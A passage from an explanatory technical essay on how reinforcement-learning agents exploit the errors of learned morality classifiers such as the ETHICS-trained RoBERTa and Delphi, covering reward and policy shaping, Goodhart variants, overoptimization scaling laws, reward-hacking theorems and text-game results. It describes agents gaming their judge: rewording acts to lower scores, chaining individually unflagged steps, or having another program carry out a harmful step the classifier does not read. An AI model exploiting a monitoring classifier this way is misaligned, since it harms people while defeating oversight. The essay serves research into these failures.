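# How agents in training exploit the errors of learned morality classifiers

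## How a learned morality classifier is built and attached to an agent

A morality classifier is a model trained on human judgments to score whether a described act is acceptable. It takes a short text, such as "I broke into a building", and outputs a number, usually the probability that people would call the act wrong. Researchers attach such classifiers to agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to earn reward, because the reward alone often doesn't penalize harm. Like every learned model, the classifier makes mistakes, so an agent that earns reward while avoiding the classifier's penalty can learn to choose harmful acts that the classifier scores as acceptable.

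### From human judgments to a score

Many of these systems draw on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to measure how well language models predict moral judgments. Its commonsense part has about 21,000 first-person stories, and the task is to predict whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. About 10,000 of the stories are one or two sentences long. Paid online workers wrote these in pairs of similar stories, only one of which contains a clear wrong. Five other workers then relabelled each story, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. The remaining 11,000 are up to six paragraphs long and come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

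These cases are easy by design, because the researchers steered workers away from divisive subjects such as mercy killing. Breaking into a building is labelled wrong, although a firefighter might have good reason to do it. The writers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain. When workers from India relabelled the short test stories, their majority verdict matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. The labels therefore reflect a fairly solid consensus, but on situations chosen because people agree about them. An agent exploring a game or a computer system won't necessarily stay within such situations.

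Training starts from a language model that has already learned from large amounts of ordinary text. The most important one here is RoBERTa-large, released in 2019. The model then goes through fine-tuning, a second and much shorter round of training. For each labelled story, it outputs a probability of "wrong", and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to bring that probability closer to the human label. After two or four passes through 13,910 stories, RoBERTa-large reached an accuracy of 90.4% on new stories, meaning its verdict matched the label on that share of them. Guessing would give 50%.

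The same model scored 63.4% on a second, harder test set, which Hendrycks and colleagues built by adversarial filtering. They trained two small language models on four fifths of the candidate stories and measured how badly each model did on the remaining fifth. They repeated this five times with different splits to give every story a difficulty score, then put the highest-scoring stories in the hard test set. They wanted to remove items that a model can get right from a telltale word without understanding what happened. This filtering was bound to lower accuracy, especially since one of the two filtering models is a compressed RoBERTa, so 63.4% is not an estimate of how the classifier does on everyday text. But the result does show that the errors cluster, since a simple mechanical search found nearly 4,000 stories on which a classifier with 90% accuracy does only moderately better than chance.

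Delphi is a much larger system and accepts more kinds of text. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments that they assembled by converting existing datasets, including the short ETHICS stories, into one question-and-answer format. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, a corpus of everyday social rules. The language model has 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Delphi responds to a statement with yes or no, and to a situation with one of three classes (good, a matter of discretion, bad) and a few words of free text. It labels "killing a bear" wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" wrong. Other changes in wording alter the verdict when they should not.

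The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), keeps the main result of 92.8% agreement with crowdworkers on unseen Norm Bank items and adds a comparison with later general-purpose models. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reached 79.4% and GPT-4 79.5%. The gap between these scores and Delphi's is weaker evidence for special moral training than it looks, because a good part of it probably comes from the format of the answers rather than moral knowledge. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% once it had worked examples, which is higher than GPT-4 scored without them.

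The journal version also adds a hybrid system, meant to reduce mistakes that people seldom make, such as misjudging "performing genocide if it creates jobs". The system splits an event into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on paraphrases of the whole event, and adds verdicts from ten fixed rules such as "do not kill". A solver then looks for the overall judgment that leaves the fewest contradictions. With the hybrid, accuracy rose 3.7% on morally charged queries from Delphi's public demo but fell 2.0% on ordinary Norm Bank items.

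Apart from the hybrid, these classifiers date from 2020 to 2022. General language models now often do the judging instead. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of such models, and they describe the models as increasingly used both as moral advisers and as agents that make ethical decisions themselves.

### Thresholds, missed harms and false alarms

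The classifier assigns a score f(a) to each act a, and a higher score means a worse act. The designer picks a threshold τ, and the system flags any act that scores above it. A missed harm is a harmful act that scores at or below τ, and a false alarm is a harmless act that scores above it. Lowering τ reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. Accuracy combines the two kinds of error and is not very informative when harm is rare. If 50 acts in 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that never flags anything is 95% accurate but misses every harm.

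In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) attached the ETHICS-trained RoBERTa-large to agents in 25 text adventure games, in which the player types commands and reads what happens. Along expert playthroughs of these games, 17.2% of the acts that earn points are immoral by the researchers' labels. To set τ, they had a language model propose 100 commands at each step of those playthroughs and compared the classifier's scores with the labels. They chose 0.39, the value at which the classifier wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless commands.

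The classifier gave the harmful command the higher score in 72.5% of random pairs of one harmful and one harmless command. This measure, known as AUROC, covers all possible thresholds, and guessing gives 50%. Because the share of harms caught can only grow as τ falls, the 72.5% must be at least 0.9 times the share caught at τ = 0.39. At that threshold, the classifier therefore caught at most 81% of the harmful commands and missed at least 19% before any agent had trained against it.

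The researchers gave the classifier only the command, with the word "I" before it and a full stop after it. The input included no description of the scene, so "I open the safe." gets the same score whoever owns the safe.

### How the agent learns

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. In a text game, the agent receives a description of the scene, called the context c, and types a command a. The game then returns a reward r (points, often zero) and a new context c′. Reinforcement learning changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward over the whole episode.

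The game agents do this through Q-values. Q(c, a) is an estimate of all the reward that will follow if the agent takes act a in context c and chooses well afterwards, with later points counting for a little less. After each step the learning procedure compares the old estimate with

r + β · max Q(c′, a′)

where β is a number slightly below one and the maximum runs over the acts available in the new scene. It then moves the old estimate some way towards this value. Credit flows backwards as a result. Picking up a key earns nothing, but it leads to a door that leads to treasure, and over many episodes its Q-value climbs.

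Hendrycks and colleagues used an existing agent called CALM, in which GPT-2, a small language model, proposes a list of commands and a separate network estimates their Q-values. In context c, the agent picks command a with probability proportional to exp Q(c, a), so when a command's Q-value rises, the agent picks it more often and the others on the list less often. Other learning algorithms adjust the policy directly instead of estimating Q-values, but they also make an action more likely when it has led to more reward than usual.

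### Reward shaping and policy shaping

The classifier can enter this loop at two points. In reward shaping, the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward:

r′ = r − λ · 1[f(a) > τ]

The bracket equals one if the classifier flags the act and zero if not. In policy shaping, the reward stays as it is and the penalty applies to the Q-value at the moment of choice:

Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ]

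In the text games λ was 0.5 and γ was 10.

In an invented scene with those settings, an agent needs lamp oil and can steal a bottle from a shop, drain the only street lamp on a dangerous road, or buy a bottle. The episode ends after the act, so once the agent has learned the scene, each act's Q-value equals its reward. The classifier flags the theft but misses the harm in draining the lamp.

| | Steal the oil | Drain the street lamp | Buy the oil |
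|---|---|---|---|
| Score f(a), with τ = 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Reward r | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of choice, no classifier | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Shaped reward r′ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of choice, reward shaping | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Shaped value Q′ | −9.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of choice, policy shaping | under 0.01% | 57% | 43% |

Reward shaping lowers the chance of at least one harmful act from 74% to 69%, and policy shaping lowers it to 57%. Both methods raise the chance of the harm the classifier misses, and the method that suppresses the theft best raises it most.

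Under reward shaping, an agent can still gain from a flagged act if the reward outweighs the penalty. If the theft were worth five points, a penalty of 0.5 would leave it the best act in the scene. Policy shaping with a γ of 10 comes close to banning flagged acts, at least while the Q-values stay small. But a penalty inside the reward spreads backwards through the Q-values like any other loss, so reward shaping also teaches the agent to avoid routes that end in flagged acts. Hendrycks and colleagues point out another advantage of reward shaping, which is that the penalty can be applied after the outcome is known, since some acts show their harm only in what follows. They also tried policy shaping with the raw score f(a) instead of the yes-or-no flag, and found that this let the classifier's noise affect the agent's choices.

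Researchers can apply a classifier even earlier, before the agent starts to learn. Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) did this with Delphi in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, because running an 11-billion-parameter model at every step of a game would take too much computation. Delphi scored commands from recorded games, along with their scenes, and the researchers trained a small command generator on those commands, weighting each by one minus the probability of "bad". The generator therefore learned little from commands that Delphi scored as bad, but a harmful command that Delphi missed kept nearly its full weight and could appear in the agent's list of options.

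### A fixed classifier and a learning agent

In all these set-ups, the classifier f stays fixed while the agent learns. The classifier was trained beforehand, on stories that people wrote or on commands from someone else's play, and the researchers measured its error rate on similar text. Each update to the agent changes which acts reach the classifier. The effect of these changes depends a good deal on how much the agent controls.

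An agent that picks from a fixed list can only shift probability among the actions on it. CALM comes close to this case, because game reward changes the Q-values but not the GPT-2 model that writes the list. If the classifier misses a harmful action on the list, the agent can learn to repeat that action, but it cannot invent new phrasing to get past the classifier.

A language model in training writes its own text, so it controls how an act is described as well as the act itself. If the classifier scores one wording of an act at 0.6 and another at 0.2, reward will favour the wording with the lower score, even if the act is the same.

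An agent that plans over many steps can exploit a different gap. It can reach a harmful result through a series of acts that each score below τ, because f(a) scores one act at a time and has no term for their combined effect. A single agent can combine these abilities. The text-game agents, for example, choose from a list at each step, but for up to 100 steps in an episode.

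## Why maximizing reward concentrates on a classifier's errors

A classifier's accuracy depends on which acts it judges, and training changes which acts an agent chooses. Suppose an environment offers 1,000 possible acts, 50 of them harmful, and a classifier flags 45 of the harmful acts and no harmless ones. It is right about 995 of the 1,000 acts. Five of the 955 acts it lets through are harmful, so an agent choosing at random from those 955 would do harm once in 191 choices on average. But if those five acts earn the most reward and the penalty rules out everything flagged, an agent fully trained to maximize reward always picks one of the five, and the classifier is wrong about every act the agent performs.

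The agent shifts gradually toward the harms the classifier missed as their Q-values rise, even if the classifier's errors stay the same. The text-game agents choose acts with probability proportional to exp Q. Suppose the classifier misses five harmful acts, and every unflagged harmless act has a Q-value of 0. If the missed harms also have a Q-value of 0, the agent picks one of them 0.5% of the time. That share rises to 44% if their Q-value is 5, and to 94% if it is 8.

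### How many chances the agent gets

The example assumed that the classifier misses some harmful option that earns high reward. The likelihood of this depends on how many such options there are. Suppose the classifier misses each one with probability 0.1, independently of the others. It catches all k of them with probability 0.9^k, so it misses at least one with probability 1 − 0.9^k. That is 10% for one option, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. The agent needs only one missed option, so it can often exploit a classifier that catches nine in ten harmful acts when a tester tries them at random. The text-game classifier missed at least 19% of harmful commands, and at that rate ten independent options would include a missed one at least 88% of the time.

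Real errors are not independent, because a classifier tends to miss acts of the same kind together. This changes the chance of a gap, even though the average number of missed options is still 0.1k. If all k options are of one kind, which the classifier either always catches or always misses, the chance of a gap stays at 10% however large k is. With fifty options in five such kinds of ten, it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Clustering therefore makes a gap less likely in any one scene. But when there is a gap, the classifier misses every act of that kind, so an agent that has learned to exploit it can keep doing so in later scenes. Errors can also be spread more evenly than if they were independent. If the classifier missed exactly one option in every ten, an agent with ten options would always have a gap.

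The other assumption is that the classifier misses harmful acts that earn reward at a rate of 0.1. Researchers measure miss rates on test stories, and rewarded harms may be easier or harder to catch than the harms in those stories. If they are blatant thefts and the classifier misses only 2% of them, it will miss at least one of ten independent options 18% of the time. If they are unusual schemes and it misses 30%, the figure is 97%. The miss rate on a test set is therefore weak evidence about this risk unless the test acts resemble the ones the agent will reach. A missed act also does damage only if the agent finds it, which depends on how widely the agent explores.

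### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure used as its proxy collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. Here the goal G is for the agent's acts to be acceptable, and the measure M is the classifier's approval, which is high when the score f(a) is low.

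Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus a random error, the acts with the highest M score well partly because they are good and partly because their error happens to be positive. An agent that picks the most approved of twenty ways to settle a debt will on average pick one that is somewhat worse than its score. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the expected goal rises by Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)) for each unit of measured approval. If the error's variance is a quarter of the goal's, that is 0.8. The goal still rises, but more slowly than the measure, so noise of this kind can't by itself make things worse. The five missed harms do more damage because the errors in that case are far from normally distributed. The classifier is exactly right about nearly every act and badly wrong about a few.

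Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization pushes the agent into situations where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. The classifier may have learned too simple a rule from ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change outside them. For example, a classifier trained on everyday stories could learn that selling something at the market price is fine. An agent that has bought all of a town's supply of a medicine can also sell at the market price, but it now sets that price. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

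In causal Goodhart, the agent acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. In stories people write, when a narrator asks to borrow a car and then takes it, the owner has usually said yes. A classifier could learn to rate acts as acceptable if they begin with asking. The agent then learns to ask and take the car regardless of the answer. Asking correlated with acceptable borrowing because owners usually consented, but asking does not guarantee consent.

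Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant call the designer a regulator. In one version, the cobra effect, the regulator adds its measure, M, to the agent's existing goal as an incentive, which has the same form as reward shaping. The agent responds by changing something the regulator did not account for. For example, if the classifier reads only the agent's own commands, the agent can have another program carry out the harmful step. It might find this method by trial and error or by working out what the classifier reads.

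### Measuring how far the agent has moved

To say how much optimization a judge can withstand, researchers need a measure of optimization. The usual one is KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares the trained policy P with the starting policy Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all acts x, and the unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as P gives more probability to acts that are rare under Q. For an agent that acts over many steps, one version averages the divergence over the situations the trained policy reaches.

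Suppose the agent starts by choosing uniformly among the 1,000 acts. A policy that always chooses uniformly among the five missed harms has a KL divergence of log 200, or 5.3 nats, from this starting policy. If it chooses them 10% of the time and otherwise chooses uniformly among the other 995 acts, the divergence is 0.21 nats. A small divergence therefore allows a rare harm to become much more common, in this case rising from 0.5% of choices to 10%.

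Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without such a penalty, a language model may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of the reward model, which is trained on human preferences between texts and gives each text a numerical score.

Best-of-n sampling optimizes without training, by drawing n answers from the starting policy and keeping the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows very slowly with n. With the 1,000 acts, 147 random draws give a divergence of about 4 nats. If the system kept the highest-reward unflagged act among those draws, it would choose one of the missed harms 52% of the time.

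### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how the true quality of a model's answers changes as the model is optimized against a learned reward model. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the measure of true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

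The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With d = √KL, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to each case and R is the gain over the starting policy. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that it held. This makes it a real prediction and not only a curve drawn through known points. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right very near d = 0, where it has an infinite slope.

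With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve looks like this.

| Samples n | KL in nats | d | True gain R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The gain peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Sixteen samples already give nine tenths of the best possible gain. Losing all of it would take 24 million samples, far more than anyone would draw for one answer, so best-of-n sampling is fairly safe with these values. Reinforcement learning has no similar practical limit on distance, since each update starts from the policy the last one produced. Its gain does fall more gently after the peak, reaching zero at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance instead of twice. With α = 1 and β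 = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7 and reaches zero at 7.4.

Reinforcement learning also required far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same progress, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. A policy can change a great deal without affecting its score, and a small, targeted change can affect it a lot.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so the true score held up better under the same pressure. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Perhaps surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak true score at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, though these are only two sizes. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the eventual fall in the true score to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect their GPT-3 models to be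 capable of adversarial strategies, so they advised caution in extrapolating from the results. That advice matters more for the much stronger agents of 2026.

The gold model is convenient, but it has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may share errors. The set-up also leaves out any gap between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want, and its reward models judged how well answers followed instructions. The experiment shows how optimization makes a learned judge less reliable, but its values of α and β can't be carried over to a morality classifier.

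*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested the curves on methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. The effect thus doesn't depend on having an explicit reward model, though the study again relied on a model to measure quality.

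Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support, a question Gao and colleagues had not clearly answered. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score. This peak rose in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the √log M fit explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A fit to log M explained 99.0%, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish it from the √log M fit for that proxy. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M fit better.

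Their theory gives a reason for growth this slow. Suppose the true qualities of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Then no policy within K nats of the starting policy, using M comparisons, can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

on average, where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the ceiling. With p = 1 and no limit on K, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. Optimization beyond about log(pM) nats can't raise the ceiling any further, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. So a developer who collects ten times as much data can afford only about 2.3 more nats. Aouad and colleagues did their experiments with best-of-n sampling and with an idealized reweighting of sampled answers. They leave training an actual policy, and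 using human labels, to future work.

More reasoning capacity doesn't necessarily make a judge more robust to overoptimization, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). For judges that reason before they score, the survey reports a gap between how well they evaluate and how well they serve as a source of reward.

### What the theorems add

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it gives one policy a higher value than another when the true reward gives it a lower value. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is truly worth more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it is imperfect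 but unhackable, because any set of rooms that scores higher than another is truly worth at least as much.

That safety depends on the robot either cleaning a room or not cleaning it. If it can act at random, the proxy and the true reward can disagree about which policy is better. The proxy values cleaning the attic half the time at 0.5 and always cleaning the kitchen at 0, while the true values are 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs of rewards always exist. They acknowledge that their definition is very strict, since a single pair of policies ranked in opposite orders makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never find that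 pair. The theorem therefore rules out a blanket guarantee but gives no estimate of how often training actually exploits a proxy.

A less demanding definition starts from how the agent behaves before training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r on the situations and acts that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than the reference policy gets. An agent choosing uniformly among the 1,000 acts does harm 5% of the time, and the correlation between the classifier's flags and the real harms is 0.95 for that agent. A policy that always picks a missed harm is never flagged, so it gets the best possible score from the classifier while doing harm every time. A high correlation on the reference policy's behaviour doesn't prevent this, and the definition places no condition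 on acts that policy never performs.

The positive result is a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) restates it to mean that the agent should maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². The χ² divergence is the average, under the reference policy, of the squared relative change in how often the agent performs each act. It penalizes concentration on rare acts much more than KL divergence does. For the policy that always picks a missed harm, √χ² is 14, while the KL divergence is 5.3. The multiple shrinks as the correlation between the proxy and true reward approaches one, so a better proxy allows the agent to depart further from the reference policy.

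Whether limiting KL divergence from the starting policy can protect against a judge's errors depends on how large the rare errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that if U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. If V is light-tailed, the average true value under such a policy can end up no higher than under the starting policy.

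An agent can raise its average reward by very rarely causing the classifier to make an enormous error. Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t², so a reward above one million has probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to one in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats from the original distribution. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, which is not heavy-tailed, the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats.

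If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the true value without bound. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice, and it fails for a morality classifier whose worst errors are on the worst acts. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide between light and heavy tails in a simple model of a measure with added error. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

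Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the starting model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Both reward models were therefore probably light-tailed, although the larger one's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

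A classifier's output lies between zero and one, so it cannot be heavy-tailed, but the task reward it is combined with can be. For example, an agent rewarded for the money it earns could make millions from a rare fraud.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret in the worst case, but that no fixed level of error is low enough for every distribution of data. Regret is the true reward an agent loses compared with the best policy available. The list of acts illustrates both results. If 1,000 acts are equally common in the test distribution, an error rate below 0.1% means there are no errors for the agent to exploit. With 10,000 equally common acts, an error rate of 0.05% leaves room for five missed harms, and the agent can exploit one if it earns the highest reward.

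## What moral agents in text games did with imperfect classifiers

These arguments assume that an agent will find the harmful acts its classifier misses. Researchers can test this in text games by labeling harmful events in a game's code and comparing the labels with what the agent does. In the games studied so far, agents did a good deal of harm that their classifiers missed, but there is little sign that they learned to seek out those misses.

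### Jiminy Cricket and its oracle

The 25 games in Jiminy Cricket are text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Graduate and computer science students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of their source code and marking the lines where something morally significant happens. Each label records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Trespassing counts as 1, theft as 2 and murder as 3. An act with a bad aspect gets a bad label even if the circumstances might justify it. Hendrycks and colleagues added up the severity of all the harm to others in an episode and called the sum immorality.

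The researchers started each agent at five points in each game, from the opening to four fifths of the way through an expert playthrough, for a total of 125 experiments per method. The agents trained for 15,000 steps, and the scores are averages over the last 50 episodes. The classifier was the ETHICS-trained RoBERTa-large, which reads only the command. For comparison, they also ran agents with an oracle, which used the game's own harm labels in place of the classifier's flags.

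| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among generated commands | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| CALM, no classifier | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping with classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping with classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping with oracle | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping with oracle | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert playthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

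Policy shaping with the classifier cut average immorality from 3.13 to 1.90, or by 39%, with almost no loss of points. Hendrycks and colleagues report a cut of 64%, but they seem to have divided the difference by 1.90 instead of 3.13, which gives about 65%. Two games, Starcross and Moonmist, account for just over half of the total fall. Across the other 23 games, immorality fell by 26%, though it rose in three of them.

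The two policy-shaping agents have the same command generator, learning procedure and penalty, and differ only in where the flags come from. The gap between 1.90 and 0.13 therefore measures the harm that the classifier's errors let through. The remaining 0.13 comes from situations the agent can't avoid, for instance when every command on its list is harmful. The classifier's flags removed 1.23 points of immorality, 41% of the 3.00 points that perfect flags removed.

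Reward shaping left a harm score of 1.26 even with the oracle, so classifier errors did not cause that part of the harm. An agent can still gain from a harmful act if the act earns more than the 0.5 penalty, and it has to do something harmful before it can learn that the act loses points. A better classifier alone would probably not have brought the score under reward shaping much below 1.26.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a classifier trained on a different part of ETHICS, which estimates how pleasant a situation is. It was worse at identifying harmful commands, and policy shaping with it gave an immorality score of 2.44 instead of 1.90. But the score for the most serious harms, such as killing a person, was lower, at 0.040 against 0.054, so the two classifiers evidently miss different kinds of harm.

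### Did reward pull the agents towards missed harms?

With the classifier in place, 61% of CALM's immorality remained. The classifier's ordinary miss rate would explain this, though the agents could also have learned to favour acts it misses. If the scores of harmful and harmless commands follow normal curves of equal width, a classifier with an AUROC of 72.5% that wrongly flags a tenth of harmless commands catches only about a third of the harmful ones. About two thirds of the harm should then remain even if learning had no effect on which harms the agent picks. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers measured the AUROC along expert playthroughs rather than on the agents' own play. Still, the totals are no evidence that the agents concentrated on missed harms.

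Reward was only weakly linked to harm in these games. Training for points raised immorality only from 2.75, the level for random choice, to 3.13. Within an episode, the agents earned most of their points early, while immorality accumulated at a nearly constant rate. In Starcross, CALM earned no points but had an immorality of 10.76. Much of the harm was probably a side effect of agents trying things out. The expert playthroughs have much higher immorality because finishing these games requires quite a lot of theft and violence, and most of the rewarded harm is in parts the agents never reached.

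### A better command generator raised harm

Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested GALAD, their agent with the Delphi-filtered command generator, on the same benchmark. They counted harm to the player as well as to others and ignored its severity, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

Their most telling comparison is between two agents that use the ETHICS classifier, not Delphi, for policy shaping. CMPS uses a command generator trained on transcripts of people playing other text games. CMPS+ uses a generator also trained on commands known to change a game's state. The better generator raised completion from 3.39% to 3.62% but raised harm from 1.48 to 2.16. That is a 46% increase, although the researchers put it at 31.4%, apparently because they divided by 2.16 instead of 1.48. CMPS+ did almost as much harm as CALM, which scored 2.35 without a classifier.

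Ammanabrolu and colleagues infer that the generator's training data are biased towards harmful behaviour. If more of the commands on the list are harmful, a classifier with the same miss rate lets more harmful commands through. A simpler version of this explanation doesn't require biased data. The new generator proposes more commands that work, and commands that the game rejects usually do no harm.

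Selection could also explain the rise in harm, since more workable commands give the agent more chances to find a rewarded harm that the classifier misses. If this were the main cause, harm should rise mostly in games where completion also rises. Harm rose in 19 of the 25 games. In Moonmist, it rose from 1.77 to 5.95 while completion fell from 9.28% to 8.21%, which favours the explanation that harm rose simply because more workable commands were available. In Suspect, harm rose from 1.73 to 4.43 and completion rose slightly, from 4.27% to 4.75%.

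The published comparisons lack two runs that would help separate the explanations, one using the new generator without a classifier and one using it with the oracle. If harm without a classifier also rose by about 46%, the generator alone could account for the change. A much smaller rise would mean that the classifier had become less effective on the new commands.

GALAD had the lowest harm of the agents without an oracle, at 1.26, and the highest completion, at 3.76%. Its harm was 15% lower than that of CMPS; the 25% reduction the researchers report is in harm per percentage point of completion. Adding a smaller version of Delphi during learning raised harm to 1.33 with policy shaping and to 1.53 with reward shaping. Reward shaping also lowered completion to 2.45%.

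Ammanabrolu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of optimizing two aims at once. Another likely reason is that the smaller Delphi had learned from the same judgments as the large one that filtered the generator, so it would tend to miss the same acts. When they used the oracle for policy shaping instead, harm fell to 0.45. Most of the remaining harm was therefore avoidable, but the smaller Delphi didn't help the agent avoid it.

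### How far people agree with the oracle

An oracle's accuracy depends on its labels. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labelled situations, each with the 15 turns that led up to it, and collected five judgments on each. The workers considered 81% of the situations morally significant. They agreed with the label on whether the act was good or bad 67% of the time, and on both that and who was affected 50% of the time. They matched the full label, including severity, only 24% of the time, so the researchers dropped severity from their scores.

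Hendrycks and colleagues had found much higher agreement between two of their own annotators, who gave the same full label to 95% of 42 scenarios. This shows that trained people can apply the scheme consistently. The crowd check tested whether ordinary readers, who knew the context, would judge the acts the same way, and they often didn't.

An agent with an immorality of 0.13 does very little that the annotators labelled as harm, but players might still object to some of what it does. The crowd check covered only situations that already had a label, so it doesn't estimate how many harms the annotators overlooked. Some of the difference between the classifier and the oracle may be disagreement about what counts as harm. The classifier learned from clear everyday cases, while the annotators marked any act with a bad aspect, so a command to break a lock could be acceptable by one standard and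 harmful by the other.

### Adding the classifier after training

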